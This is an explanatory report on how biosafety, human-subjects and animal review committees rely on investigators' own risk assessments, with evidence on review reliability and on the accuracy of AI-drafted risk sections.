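# Reliance on proposer-written risk assessments when an AI system drafts the proposal

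## What does a review committee receive, and who writes it?

Many experiments in biology and medicine need a committee's approval before they can start. The committee works mainly from a written application, in which the scientists explain why the experiment is worth doing, what could go wrong and how they will prevent it. AI systems can now write all or part of this application, and some can also propose the experiment. Review procedures developed when the person describing the hazards was normally the one who would work with them, or someone in the same laboratory.

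In the United States, three kinds of local committee do most of this reviewing. An institutional review board (IRB) decides whether research on human participants may go ahead, weighing the risks to them against the expected benefits and checking how the researchers will obtain consent. An institutional animal care and use committee (IACUC) decides whether a study justifies its use of animals and does enough to limit their pain. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) decides whether work with engineered genetic material, and at many institutions with pathogens and toxins too, can proceed safely and under what precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, calls the three the "foundational pillars" of institutional oversight in its *Request for Comment* (2026). Of the three, the IBC's decision depends most directly on an assessment of hazards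 to laboratory staff and the public.

### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Biosafety committees use two easily confused scales, both running from 1 to 4. One of them, the risk group, ranks the microbe. NIH's (2024) Guidelines for research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid molecules (roughly, engineered DNA and RNA) put an agent in risk group 1 if it causes no disease in healthy adults. Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and often preventable or treatable. Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease for which a treatment may exist, and group 4 agents cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually no treatment.

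A biosafety level ranks a laboratory by its combination of working practices, safety equipment and rooms, from level 1, the least strict, to level 4, the strictest. All three are forms of containment, which means anything that keeps a hazard from reaching people or the environment. Containment can also be biological, as when engineers disable a virus so that it cannot reproduce.

The risk group and the containment level often match, but they can differ. Dengue virus belongs to risk group 2 and a laboratory may grow it at level 2, yet NIH recommends stricter containment once researchers inoculate animals with it. A strain that has permanently lost its known virulence factors may qualify for a lower level than its parent. Whoever writes the assessment therefore starts with the risk group, then works out how the doses, volumes, needles and inserted genes in this particular experiment raise or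 lower the danger. NIH concedes in the Guidelines that this is "ultimately a subjective process".

### One application, from form to vote

Safe Science Therapeutics' *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) Meeting Agenda* (2023) is a mock packet of the papers a review committee receives. The company is invented, and the agenda carries the name of a consultancy, Environmental Health & Engineering. The packet also includes the minutes of the previous year's meeting and a ten-page application, protocol 23-02, from a Dr H. Jones.

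The study is routine cancer research. A gene called HDAC6 is unusually active in lung cancer cells, and Jones wants to see what happens when CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, switches it off in mice with lung cancer and in cultured mouse cells. A lentiviral vector, which is a virus of the HIV family stripped of the genes it needs to reproduce, carries CRISPR into the cells. Jones's laboratory would make its own vector in HEK293 cells, a common human cell line, and inject it into the mice. The vector is "third generation", which means that its designers spread the viral components over several pieces of DNA so that they are unlikely to recombine into a working virus.

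The risk section is five sentences long. Jones says that the vector could recombine into a virus that can replicate, and that a worker who accidentally injects the vector could develop a tumour or suffer some other effect. Jones also says that HEK293 cells might carry human bloodborne pathogens or cause tumours, that the vector silences a suspected cancer gene rather than boosting it, and that CRISPR might have unintended effects. The routes of exposure listed are aerosols and contaminated sharps. Jones does not estimate how likely or how serious any of these events would be, though Case Western Reserve University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) Researcher Manual* (2026) treats both as parts of a risk assessment.

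Most of the remaining pages are tick-boxes for safeguards. Staff will wear lab coats, gloves and safety glasses at level 2. They will use sealed centrifuge rotors and self-retracting needles, and treat the mice as biohazardous for 72 hours after the injection.

The form also has contradictions and blanks. Jones answers "No" to the question whether the study uses human material, next to a note that cell lines count, and two pages later lists HEK293 cells. Jones indicates that nobody will handle the mice during the 72 hours, but also that research staff will change the cages in that period. The boxes for cage labelling, the vector's dose and its tropism are empty. Tropism means which species and cell types the vector can enter, and it bears on what a needle-stick could do to a worker. An attentive committee can find the contradictions by comparing pages, but only Jones can say how much vector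 the laboratory intends to inject.

The next steps vary by institution. At Case Western Reserve University, the committee meets monthly, and the principal investigator (PI), the scientist who leads the project and is responsible for it, submits the application a month before a meeting. The committee can then approve it, approve it subject to changes or training, postpone a decision until more information arrives, or reject it. The mock company's committee meets about once a year. Its agenda for 17 May 2023 allows one hour in total for protocol 23-02, the old minutes, the biosafety officer's report and a training session on lentiviral vectors.

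The packet contains no vote on Jones's study, but minutes from May 2022 show how the same committee handled a similar one. A laboratory planned to put human immune cells, altered with a lentiviral vector, into mice. Six people attended the meeting: the chair, two subject experts, two community members and the biosafety officer. The community members asked the recorded questions. One asked whether the vector would carry cancer-causing genes, and the PI said no. The same member asked about disinfectants, which included a product registered for use against HIV and hepatitis B. The other noticed that the application mentioned low doses of staphylococcal toxins but left the toxins table empty, which mattered because larger quantities can trigger separate federal rules. The committee approved the protocol on condition that the gaps be filled. The PI was to supply the toxin details, and the biosafety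 officer was to correct a wrong citation of the NIH Guidelines and follow up on the disinfectants.

These minutes were invented as a model of good practice, and may well be tidier than real ones. Real minutes are now easier to find because institutions must publish those of any IBC meeting held since 1 June 2025, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page. The exchange about cancer-causing genes is still instructive. The committee member asked the right question, the PI answered it, and the minutes show no further check. The committee could probably have done little else at that meeting except ask for the vector's sequence.

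### Which parts only the proposer can supply

In the University of Georgia's *UGA Institutional Biosafety Committee Protocol Review Form* (2025), the principal investigator (PI) describes the agents, the genes, the procedures and the largest volumes the laboratory will grow. For every agent that can harm people or animals, the PI describes the symptoms, the severity of the disease and how it spreads. The PI also lists each team member's experience, identifies the sections of the NIH Guidelines that apply and proposes the biosafety level. A small box on the first page, marked for the committee's use, holds the protocol number, the date received, the type of review and the decision.

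The proposer writes the first version of nearly everything the committee receives. The committee can check only some parts of the application against other sources.

| Part of the application | Protocol 23-02 | Other possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and inserted genes | Lentiviral vector carrying CRISPR against HDAC6 | None for the plan itself; reviewers can compare it with a vector map, which Case Western Reserve University and the University of Georgia both require |
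| Procedures and doses | Injection, dissection, centrifuging, cell sorting; dose blank | None before the work starts; inspection afterwards |
| Hazards | Five sentences | Members' own expertise, published risk-group lists and biosafety handbooks |
| Containment level | Level 2, with 72 hours of animal precautions | The committee, which must reach its own judgment |
| Applicable section of the Guidelines | No field on the form | Biosafety officer or committee members |
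| Training | Only a question about shipping | The institution's training records |
| Rooms and equipment | Tick-boxes | Biosafety officer, by inspection |

The top two rows matter most when an AI system drafts the proposal. A reviewer who knows lentiviral vectors can supply a missing hazard from memory, but only after learning that the experiment uses one. If the description of the plan is wrong, even a careful, expert committee may assess a different experiment from the one planned.

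### Who must assess the risk

In its 2024 Guidelines, NIH divides the work between the PI and the IBC. The PI makes an initial risk assessment, starting from the agent's risk group, then makes an "initial determination" of the containment required and selects the laboratory practices. The IBC must then make an "independent assessment" of the containment levels and assess the facilities, the procedures, and the staff's training and expertise. The committee needs at least five members, at least two of them with no other tie to the institution, and no member may take part in approving their own project. It must include a biosafety officer if the institution works at level 3 or 4, on a large scale, or with gene drives (genetic elements that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows). A level 2 study like Jones's would not by itself require an institution to appoint one.

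The Guidelines leave some room for interpretation in the word "independent". Another passage says the committee must "approve the risk assessment", which sounds more like checking someone else's work than doing one's own. Texas A&M University-Kingsville's *IBC FAQs* similarly tells researchers that the PI determines the biosafety level and the IBC reviews that determination. A committee could satisfy this wording by reading Jones's five sentences and finding nothing wrong with them. To satisfy the stricter wording, "independent", it would have to work out for itself what could go wrong with a lentiviral vector in mice and then compare its answer with Jones's. Either way, the facts of the experiment come from Jones, so the committee is independent only in its judgment. How much independence committees exercise in practice is an empirical question.

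The PI also has a say in whether the committee reviews the work before it begins. Most experiments with viral vectors in live animals need prior approval. But the Guidelines have a less strict category in which the PI may start work on the day the committee receives notice, and the PI determines whether an experiment belongs there. Other work is exempt. A mistaken description can therefore let work begin without prior review, as well as mislead reviewers. The University of Georgia also has PIs state whether their work could make a pathogen more dangerous. That answer matters more since the White House released a policy restricting such research in July 2026 (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*).

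NIH plans to replace the Guidelines with a new Biosafety Policy. It released a draft on 19 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. It had not published a final version by early December, so the 2024 Guidelines still apply, and it intends the new policy to take effect six months after publication. The draft would extend oversight from engineered genetic material to most biological hazards to human health, including unmodified pathogens. The PI would still make "an initial risk assessment", and the committee's review would still have to include an "independent risk assessment" of the containment the work needs.

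Two of the proposed changes would affect how many people read the proposer's account. NIH does not now permit delegated review, in which one member or a small group approves a study on the committee's behalf. The draft would allow it for several kinds of lower-risk work, including some viral vectors that do not integrate into the host's DNA (NIH, 2026). Protocol 23-02 would still go to the full committee because it uses lentiviral vectors, which normally do integrate. The other change would require NIH itself to set the containment for new agents that the standard US biosafety handbook does not cover. But the evidence the committee sends to NIH may include data that the investigator generated, so even federal review could rest partly on the proposer's material.

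The draft mentions artificial intelligence once, in its definition of a "novel agent", as a tool that might help create an organism. It has no provision on AI systems that write the application.

Great Britain, like the United States, has the proposer assess the risks and a committee check the assessment. Under the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014, the person or organisation responsible for the work must assess its risks and take advice on the assessment from a genetic modification safety committee. The assessment puts work with modified microorganisms into one of four classes, and the class determines how much the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, must know or approve before the work begins. British law gives the state a larger direct role in dangerous work than the US Guidelines do, but the first account of the hazards still comes from those who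 want to do the experiment.

### Four degrees of AI involvement

"Written with AI" can mean very different things, and protocol 23-02 is a convenient way to separate them.

With language polishing, Jones writes the five sentences and an AI system corrects the English. Jones thought of every hazard on the page. The term "AI-drafted" is best kept for text that an AI system wrote in substance, whether or not a person edited it afterwards, so Jones's polished text does not count.

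When an AI system drafts the risk section, Jones still supplies the facts about the experiment, in notes on the vector, the cell line and the needles. The system makes the first choice of which hazards to name and how worrying to make them sound, and Jones then edits the draft. How heavily a PI edits may depend on how conscientious and how busy they are.

An AI system that drafts the whole application from a grant proposal or a short prompt also describes the procedures, ticks the safeguards and proposes the containment level. In protocol 23-02, the dose was left blank. A person who has not settled on a dose may leave the field empty, and an empty field prompts a question, as the empty toxins table did in 2022. An AI system could fill the field with a plausible figure that nobody in the laboratory has chosen. The form would then look more complete, and the committee would no longer see a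 gap to ask about.

In an AI-conceived experiment, the system has also picked the gene, the vector and the animal, and written the rationale for those choices. Jones still signs the application and vouches for it. But if a committee member asks whether the vector will carry cancer-causing genes, Jones may have to consult the document or the system that wrote it, while a PI who designed the study could answer from knowledge of the plan.

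The boundaries are not always clear in practice. A PI might design the experiment, let an AI system describe the hazards, and then rewrite half of the descriptions. The finished form may not show who wrote what. At the University of Georgia, the PI certifies that the information is complete, accurate and consistent with any funding proposals. A PI could sign that statement in good faith at any of the four degrees, because it doesn't cover who wrote the application.

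## How far did committees rely on investigators before AI drafting?

Review committees relied heavily on investigators' accounts long before AI systems could write them, and they often approved applications that left out relevant information. The best measurements come from animal research. The evidence on biosafety committees consists mostly of opinions from people who work with them, so it is a poor baseline for judging what AI drafting has changed.

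### Gaps in approved animal experiments

In Switzerland, anyone who wants to experiment on animals needs a licence from the canton, the regional government. Officials read a detailed written description of the experiment and weigh the harm to the animals against the knowledge the experiment should produce. The design matters because a badly biased experiment may harm the animals without producing any knowledge.

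Vogt, Reichlin and colleagues (2016), in *Authorization of Animal Experiments Is Based on Confidence Rather than Evidence of Scientific Rigor*, checked whether applications gave officials enough information to judge the experiments' scientific rigor. They scored 1,277 approved applications from 2008, 2010 and 2012 on seven standard precautions against bias, crediting a precaution if the applicant described it for at least one experiment in the application.

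| Precaution | Meaning | Did the form ask for it? | Applications describing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Naming the main result in advance | Yes | 18.5% |
| Allocation concealment | Hiding which group the next animal will join | No | 17.6% |
| Randomization | Assigning animals to groups by chance | No | 12.6% |
| Inclusion and exclusion criteria | Fixing which animals will count | No | 11.4% |
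| Sample size calculation | Working out how many animals the study needs | Yes | 7.9% |
| Blinding | Hiding the groups from whoever measures the results | No | 3.2% |
| Statistical analysis plan | Setting out the analysis in detail | Yes | 2.4% |

Of the 1,277 applications, 711 (56%) described none of the seven precautions, and the most thorough described six. Applicants were more thorough on six other items, including the number of animals, the expected severity and what would happen to the animals afterwards. For these, the median application supplied 80% of what the form required.

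Vogt and colleagues conclude that Swiss officials license experiments on "implicit confidence rather than explicit evidence of scientific rigor". The application form asked about only three of the seven precautions, so applicants can't be blamed for leaving out the other four. But if officials had insisted on answers about the three it did ask about, every approved application would have scored at least three out of seven. Some applicants may have answered too vaguely to score, since Vogt and colleagues did not count general remarks about statistics as a plan, but officials still accepted those answers.

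According to Vogt and colleagues, many applications, including most of those from private companies, never go through grant review, so officials cannot always rely on grant reviewers to judge scientific quality. The officials' confidence may still be justified, because a laboratory can randomize its animals without mentioning it on a form. When the same team surveyed Swiss animal researchers, the answers suggested that published papers understate how often laboratories take these precautions, but also that there was considerable room for improvement. Papers were not much more informative than applications. Of 50 that came out of the approved experiments, 23 described none of the seven precautions.

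Some of the variation may have come more from writing than from laboratory practice. Applications in German scored significantly higher than those in English or French. Vogt and colleagues suggest that people may give more detail when writing in their native language, although they could not rule out differences between regional authorities or between the two scorers. If fluency played a part, an AI system could raise an application's score without any change to the experiment.

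The study has two limits as evidence about biosafety. Its seven precautions concern whether the results will be trustworthy, and officials who are lax about statistics might still be strict about hazards. It also covers only approved applications, so it cannot show whether officials rejected worse ones. Vogt and colleagues found no trend toward fuller descriptions as the procedures became more severe.

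Evidence from Sweden bears a little more directly on hazards. Varga (2013), in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, describes an analysis of 2002 applications to use genetically modified animals, which Swedish committees often approved despite insufficient information on ethically relevant points. Azilagbetor, Shaw and Elger (2024) report in *Animal Research Regulation* that some applicants had indicated they knew the modification might affect the animals' welfare in unintended ways.

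### Two committees, one protocol

Gaps in the paperwork would matter less if committees could reach sound judgments without the missing information. One partial test is whether two committees agree on the same application. Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, took 150 real protocols, three from each of 50 US animal committees, and had a second committee review each one.

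The two committees' decisions on the same protocols were statistically unrelated. When one committee disapproved a protocol, the other usually approved it. Reviewers judged 61% of the protocols hard to understand, poorly designed, or unconvincing about the type and number of animals.

The members evidently used their own judgment, since committees that approved everything would have agreed perfectly. But whether a protocol was approved depended a great deal on which members read it, so a weakness that one committee caught could easily have passed at another. The main result calls for some caution because, if disapprovals were rare, 150 protocols would include only a few of them, and modest agreement would be hard to detect.

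According to Varga's account of the study, reviewers disagreed significantly on every aspect of the protocols except the pain the animals could expect, for which they had detailed criteria. An earlier experiment had a similar result. In 1989 the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser sent four invented protocols to 32 US committees, which generally agreed on the need to reduce pain and distress but agreed less about how to assess the justification for using animals at all.

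Biosafety committees have written criteria of this kind in the risk groups and the NIH Guidelines, so they may agree more often about the containment level than the animal committees did about scientific merit. This is a guess, though, and two committees that read the same incomplete description could agree on level 2 and both be wrong.

### What biosafety professionals report

*Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest recent survey of the field, which went to members of a professional association and to the contacts that IBCs list with NIH. Of 1,096 people, 541 responded, 520 of them in the United States. The survey mainly covered research that could create a dangerous pathogen or be misused, but it also provides some evidence on how well institutions can check what researchers tell them.

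Staffing varies widely. Of the 392 respondents who said how many biosafety or biosecurity practitioners their institution had, 87 (22%) answered none or one, and 137 (35%) answered five or more. These figures count respondents, not institutions, and several respondents may share an employer. A lone biosafety officer presumably has less time to look beyond the application. About one in eight of those who answered did not know whether their workplace did research covered by the federal policy on dual-use research, which is research that others could use to cause harm. Some may have had jobs that didn't require them to know, but others probably depended on the investigators to tell them.

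Gillum and colleagues also found that institutions with larger biosafety teams reported more effective channels for reporting non-compliance, such as anonymous hotlines. Without such channels, a committee may have no way of learning that a laboratory is not following its application. But the survey relied on professionals' answers and did not compare any risk section with the work that followed.

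The biosafety association, ABSA International (2026), sent NIH anonymous comments from its surveys in March 2026. These are individual opinions, and people with complaints may have been the most likely to write. A biosafety officer who had moved from defence research to a university described "checking the box" at institutions that give biosafety a low priority. Another commenter called laboratories outside the federal registration scheme for the most dangerous agents "self-policed" and much less compliant than registered ones. One of the most popular comments warned against administrators with no laboratory experience "rubber stamping" approvals, but its writer did not claim to have seen this happen.

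However, one commenter considered the current level of oversight appropriate. Another mentioned that clinical trial sponsors and the IBCs reviewing the trials do not always agree on a product's biosafety level, so at least some committees reach their own conclusions about containment.

The evidence on how well IBCs check PIs' risk assessments is thin. Neither Gillum and colleagues nor ABSA International measured how often a committee raises the containment level that a PI proposed, how often it finds a hazard the PI left out, or how often an approved risk section later turns out to be wrong. Audit and inspection records could help with the last question, but one ABSA commenter, arguing for a national repository, described the data on incidents, inspections and compliance as "dispersed and unpublished".

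The committee minutes that institutions must now publish should let researchers count some of the changes that committees demand. But these minutes will not provide a baseline free of AI drafting, because investigators could already use AI systems to draft their applications when the requirement took effect. A better comparison would need older applications and minutes from institutions' own files, scored as Vogt and colleagues scored the Swiss ones.

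Until someone does that work, the baseline for biosafety rests partly on an analogy with animal research, and that analogy could mislead in either direction. IBCs may be more demanding about risk than Swiss officials were about statistics, because IBCs mainly review hazards and some biosafety officers make their own assessments. But several ABSA commenters wanted IBCs to have the same standing as IRBs and IACUCs, which suggests that they consider IBCs weaker.

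### The death of Ellen Roche

In one case from human-subjects research, an investigator and a committee missed the same published hazard. Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, volunteered for a study at Johns Hopkins University in 2001. To study how a deep breath relaxes the airways, the researchers had volunteers inhale hexamethonium, a drug that blocks certain nerve signals. Roche was the third to inhale it, and she died that June.

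The federal Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees IRBs, visited the university in July and issued its findings on 19 July. OHRP (2001) concluded that neither the investigators nor the IRB had obtained published literature linking hexamethonium to lung damage, which it called "readily available" through routine database searches and recent textbooks. The drug was not then approved for use in humans and had never been approved for inhalation. The IRB had neither received nor requested any information on the toxicity of inhaled hexamethonium in animals. It did not know that the investigators had bought the chemical from a supplier that labelled it for laboratory use only.

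The danger may have been harder to find than OHRP implied. According to *1966 and all that*, a 2001 article in *The Lancet*, the reports did not appear in a search of PubMed, the standard medical database, which then went back only to the mid-1960s; older citations were in a separate database. The investigators had searched PubMed and one current textbook, according to White (2020) in *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*. Their search did not go far enough, and the IRB did not extend it.

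The literature they did find was also misleading. The lead investigator's main evidence that people could safely inhale large doses was a 1978 study from the University of California, San Francisco. California Healthline's *UCSF 1978 Study Didn’t Report Outcomes in Research Similar to Johns Hopkins Asthma Study* reports that, after Roche's death, the university disclosed that two of the study's volunteers had become ill, one of them seriously, and that the researchers had not reported it. An IRB member who looked up the investigator's main reference would have been reassured. To find the danger, the member would have had to search for the drug by name rather than rely on the investigator's references.

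This committee did not conduct a proper review, so a careful one might have caught the problem. OHRP found that the IRB had approved the study without the full-meeting review that the rules required, and that the university's boards did not individually discuss most new protocols at full meetings. It suspected that the volume of work had overwhelmed the medical school's boards. Boards can also improve quickly. In a second letter that October, OHRP (2001) praised the quality of recent reviews by the board that had approved Roche's study, but still found that the university's boards sometimes lacked the information they needed.

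Some of the failures came after approval, so reviewing the application could not have prevented them. The investigators changed the solution and the device that delivered it without asking the IRB. The first volunteer to inhale hexamethonium had a cough, shortness of breath and reduced lung function for eight days. The investigators gave the drug to others before those symptoms had cleared and before reporting them to the IRB.

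This case shows that a second reader adds little protection if they consult only what the first reader supplied. But it is a single case, known because somebody died, so it is not evidence of how often such failures happen.

### Why reliance can still be sensible

Committees do not have the time or knowledge to reconstruct every experiment, and relying heavily on the proposer does not necessarily mean that review has failed. Azilagbetor and colleagues make this case for animal research, where committees approve almost everything. They cite figures showing no rejections in several European countries, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany. They point out that researchers know the criteria and weigh the harms before applying, that funders have often already screened the project, and that animal-welfare staff may have helped plan it. Researchers also have reason to avoid submitting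 a hopeless application, which would waste their time and money.

Committees can also improve a study without rejecting it. Varga reports that between 1989 and 2000, Swedish committees approved 18% of applications only after changes, most of which were meant to reduce the animals' suffering. Azilagbetor and colleagues still don't regard high approval rates as proof that review is working well. Scientists tend to dominate committee discussions, and repeated small changes can make a study of doubtful value look acceptable.

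In biosafety, there are four main reasons for trusting the proposer's account. AI drafting affects them to different degrees.

The principal investigator normally knows the work best. In the mock application for protocol 23-02, Dr Jones knew the cell line, the laboratory and the people who would handle the needles, and no committee could learn as much from a ten-page form. If an AI system drafts the risk section from Jones's notes, it may have the facts, but perhaps nobody who knows the room and the staff has used them to imagine what could go wrong there. If the system also conceived the experiment, Jones may know little more about the plan than the committee does.

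The committee can also question the PI. The value of this depends mostly on the PI having thought through the risks, because otherwise questions won't bring out knowledge that the form left out. Questioning is still of some use in that case, since it's important for the committee to know that the PI can't answer.

AI drafting affects liability less, at least on paper, because the PI signs the application whoever wrote it. The sanctions can be severe. After Roche's death, OHRP suspended research at Johns Hopkins, affecting about 2,400 studies, according to California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*. Most resumed within days. But the threat of punishment makes an application more reliable only if it leads the PI to check the contents. A PI who checks an AI-drafted risk section line by line may give the committee nearly as much assurance as one who wrote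 it. Liability does little to prevent accidents if the PI signs without checking, though it still establishes who is to blame afterward.

Inspection is the check that depends least on who or what assessed the risks, because a biosafety officer can see whether a laboratory has the right cabinet and sharps containers. But inspectors may look mainly for the safeguards in the approved application, so if the draft missed a hazard, they may miss it too. Inspection also comes after the committee has decided, and some of the ABSA comments suggest that it is uneven between institutions.

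Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, defends imperfect review more broadly. He argues that an IRB's decision is only one part of protecting participants, and possibly the part furthest from the day-to-day work in which harm occurs. Much of the protection comes later, from monitoring and from how investigators treat participants. The same is true of a laboratory working with viruses. But these later protections also depend on someone present recognising trouble when it starts, and a PI who has worked through the hazards beforehand is probably more likely to see an eight-day cough as a reason to stop.

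## How accurate are risk sections written by AI systems?

Review boards report that they already receive applications written partly by AI systems, but nobody has a reliable count. In Kusterbeck's *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* (2025), Thomas Harter, who chairs the IRB at the US hospital group Emplify Health-Gundersen, describes protocols that members concluded were written by AI because they did not follow the usual format. The members may have been right, but a new research coordinator could also ignore the format, and an AI draft that followed it would probably have gone unnoticed. The board has since added questions about AI use to its form. Challace Pahlevan-Ibrekic, who directs regulatory affairs at the Feinstein Institutes for Medical Research, told Kusterbeck that institutions won't know how much AI shapes research design until researchers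 have to disclose it.

### Estimates from grant proposals

The closest measure comes from grant proposals, because funders publish abstracts of the projects they support, and anyone can search these for signs of AI-written text.

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, combined public awards from NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) with confidential proposals from two large US universities, including unsuccessful ones. They had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rewrite abstracts from 2021, and used the differences in vocabulary to estimate what share of the sentences in later abstracts an AI system had modified. That share rose sharply from 2023. Individual abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no AI text and the other with around 10–15%. Qian and colleagues call the second group substantive use, but 10–15% of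 a short abstract is a sentence or two, which could be language polishing.

*LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) looked for heavier use by counting words and phrases that language models overuse in 221,425 funded abstracts. Naser then estimated how many more abstracts were unusually full of them than before ChatGPT. The excess was 4.0–8.4% of abstracts at NSF, 2.8–6.8% at UK Research and Innovation and 1.4–3.7% at NIH. Naser treats these figures as lower bounds, assuming that writing styles would otherwise have stayed the same. At NSF and UK Research and Innovation, these words have become less frequent since a peak in 2024–2025. Researchers may be using AI less, newer models may use fewer of these words, or writers may have learned to remove them.

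The highest estimate comes from Japan. Koshiba and Ida-Kimura (2026), in *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects*, trained a classifier to separate human abstracts from AI-generated ones. It labelled about 20% of the abstracts for projects funded in fiscal year 2026 as AI-generated. In testing, the classifier mislabelled 278 of 49,683 human abstracts. However, the AI texts in that test were unedited and came from two models, so the classifier may be less reliable on real applications.

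None of these studies examined a risk section. Koshiba and Ida-Kimura expect that most researchers who used AI were summarising a plan they had already written. They also point out that researchers have good reason to save time on grant applications, which are only a means to an end. This probably applies even more to a biosafety form, which brings in no money. The share of AI-drafted risk sections could therefore be higher than any of these figures, but this is a guess.

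### Faults that review offices describe

The most detailed list of faults is in Ohio University's *Guidance on Use of AI for the IRB Submission Process*, which covers research on human participants. The guidance is undated but mentions Google Bard, which Google renamed in early 2024, so it probably describes early systems.

Ohio's form requires researchers to describe how and where they will obtain consent, and who will obtain it. Staff have seen AI-written answers that cover why consent matters but not what the study will do to obtain it. A similar biosafety answer about sharps would describe the danger of needle-sticks and leave out where the used needles go. When a researcher has an AI system answer the form one question at a time, the procedures listed under one question often differ from those listed under another. AI-written consent forms also tend to get local rules wrong. They often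 list the IRB as the contact for participants' concerns, but at Ohio the contact is the director of research compliance.

According to the guidance, AI systems also often fail to cite their sources. Harter describes a worse problem, in which they cite papers that do not exist.

Ohio University gives no counts for the items on its list, and some of them, such as plagiarism, are warnings rather than problems its staff report seeing. San Diego State University's *Using AI in Human Subjects Research* repeats the list almost word for word, so it does not count as a second observation. Review offices are most likely to notice AI text when it is bad. People also contradict themselves on forms, as Dr Jones did in the mock application for protocol 23-02.

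Tools built for the purpose have not necessarily been better. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI-written applications to all three kinds of committee and cites a preliminary review of 42 AI tools for IRB applications. In that review, only four tools had any training specific to IRBs, and only five could describe what an IRB does, what research it reviews and what informed consent normally requires.

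*Why AI can't write risk assessments (and why humans still matter)* (University of Cambridge, 2025) describes a small test by staff in the university's chemical engineering department. They asked ChatGPT for a risk assessment of an experiment with hydrochloric acid and gave it no other context. It wrote one for a "School Science Laboratory" and recommended following the school's rules on chemical waste. The department's safety manager, Jessica Fitzgibbon, concluded that AI-written assessments are not specific and cannot cover work that nobody has done before.

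The trial only weakly supports the first conclusion, because a request with no context was almost certain to get a generic answer. The second conclusion seems too strong, because most new experiments combine familiar hazards. Jones's study may be new, but it uses lentiviral vectors, needles and mice, which are all familiar. More worryingly, ChatGPT made up a location when it could have asked for one.

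### LABSHIELD and the recognition of laboratory hazards

In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems recognise hazards in a laboratory. They photographed a workbench, a fume hood and a sink with a robot's cameras, and built 164 tasks around the scenes, ranging from harmless operations to ones that the robot should refuse. They gave the images to 33 models, which answered multiple-choice questions in one part of the test. In the other part, the models had to identify the unsafe factors in the scene and the kinds of accident these could cause, and then plan safe actions. People with training in the field took the same test.

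The table gives results in per cent for the human group and three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o (released in May 2024), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (both from late 2025). The safety score is an average over the open-ended part, and GPT-5.2 had the highest score of any model in the main results.

| Measure | Humans | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 92.0 | 73.2 | 76.4 | 77.1 |
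| Safety score | 87.3 | 41.7 | 53.7 | 52.6 |
| Unsafe factors found | 84.8 | 33.1 | 70.4 | 67.5 |
| Listed unsafe factors that were correct | 89.6 | 34.0 | 41.8 | 44.3 |
| Accident types found | 89.6 | 28.5 | 60.8 | 52.2 |
| Listed accident types that were correct | 87.8 | 27.5 | 26.4 | 36.4 |
| Severe hazards underestimated | 5.5 | 28.6 | 32.9 | 22.9 |

The models did much better when they could choose from a list of answers. On the multiple-choice questions about reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 91.5%, against 98.2% for the humans. When it had to identify the problems itself, it missed about three in ten unsafe factors, and more than half of the factors it listed were wrong. Writing a risk section is closer to identifying problems than to choosing from a list. A draft with the same error rates would leave out some hazards and include many irrelevant ones, but it might still look very thorough.

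GPT-5.2 found about twice as many of the problems as GPT-4o, so this ability improved quickly. But its lists of accident types were no more accurate, and it underestimated severe hazards about as often. Developers have since released stronger models, which may well have narrowed the gap with humans. It is less clear whether these models also judge severity better, because GPT-5.2 did not improve on GPT-4o in that respect.

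LABSHIELD probably makes AI systems look worse at drafting than they are, because some of their errors were visual. GPT-4o and other models tended to overlook transparent glassware, for example, which would not matter if a PI's notes mentioned the flask. Performance on safety also fell substantially when Sun and colleagues removed the explicit safety standards from the prompt. A PI who supplies the institution's biosafety manual is therefore likely to get a better draft than one who supplies only a grant proposal.

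Other tests rely less on a view of the room. Sun and colleagues compare their test with LabSafetyBench, an earlier set of 3,128 items on laboratory safety that does not involve a robot. They warn of "paper safety", where a model can recite the rules correctly in text but fails to apply them to a real scene. A committee is particularly exposed to this problem because it also works from written documents.

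### AI and human assessments of the same task

The most direct comparison comes from the building industry. Lawani, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Of Human Point Of Work Risk Assessment vs Artificial Intelligence*, gave ChatGPT and 25 postgraduate construction management students the same description of a job, including the tools, workers and site. The students identified 21 types of hazard. ChatGPT identified 20, including nine that the students had missed, but it missed ten of theirs.

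The students' 21 hazards appear to be the combined findings of 25 people. If so, a typical student found fewer, and this is a good result for ChatGPT. But students are not experienced site managers, and the counts do not show which of the missed hazards could have killed someone. Together the two lists contained 30 types of hazard, and each left out about a third of them. On this evidence, a person and an AI system working separately would produce a much better combined list than either would alone. A PI who starts from the AI draft loses some of that benefit, because the draft may influence which hazards come to mind.

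Two smaller studies had people or a model judge AI-written assessments. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2025), 12 safety and cybersecurity experts read an assessment of forestry machinery written by a version of Meta's Llama model. None considered it trustworthy, and six said they would not trust it because of inaccuracies, inconsistencies and missing information. The experts knew a model had written it, which may have made them stricter.

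The other study, *HARNESS* (2025), describes a system that uses records of past incidents to write risk reports for hazardous work at the US Department of Energy. GPT-4 graded 20 of the reports and gave them an average of 5.0 out of 5 for accuracy but only 3.0 for both completeness and specificity, because they covered the major hazards but missed some that were specific to the facility. A language model is a questionable judge of another model's work, and GPT-4 may have missed the same hazards as the system that wrote the reports.

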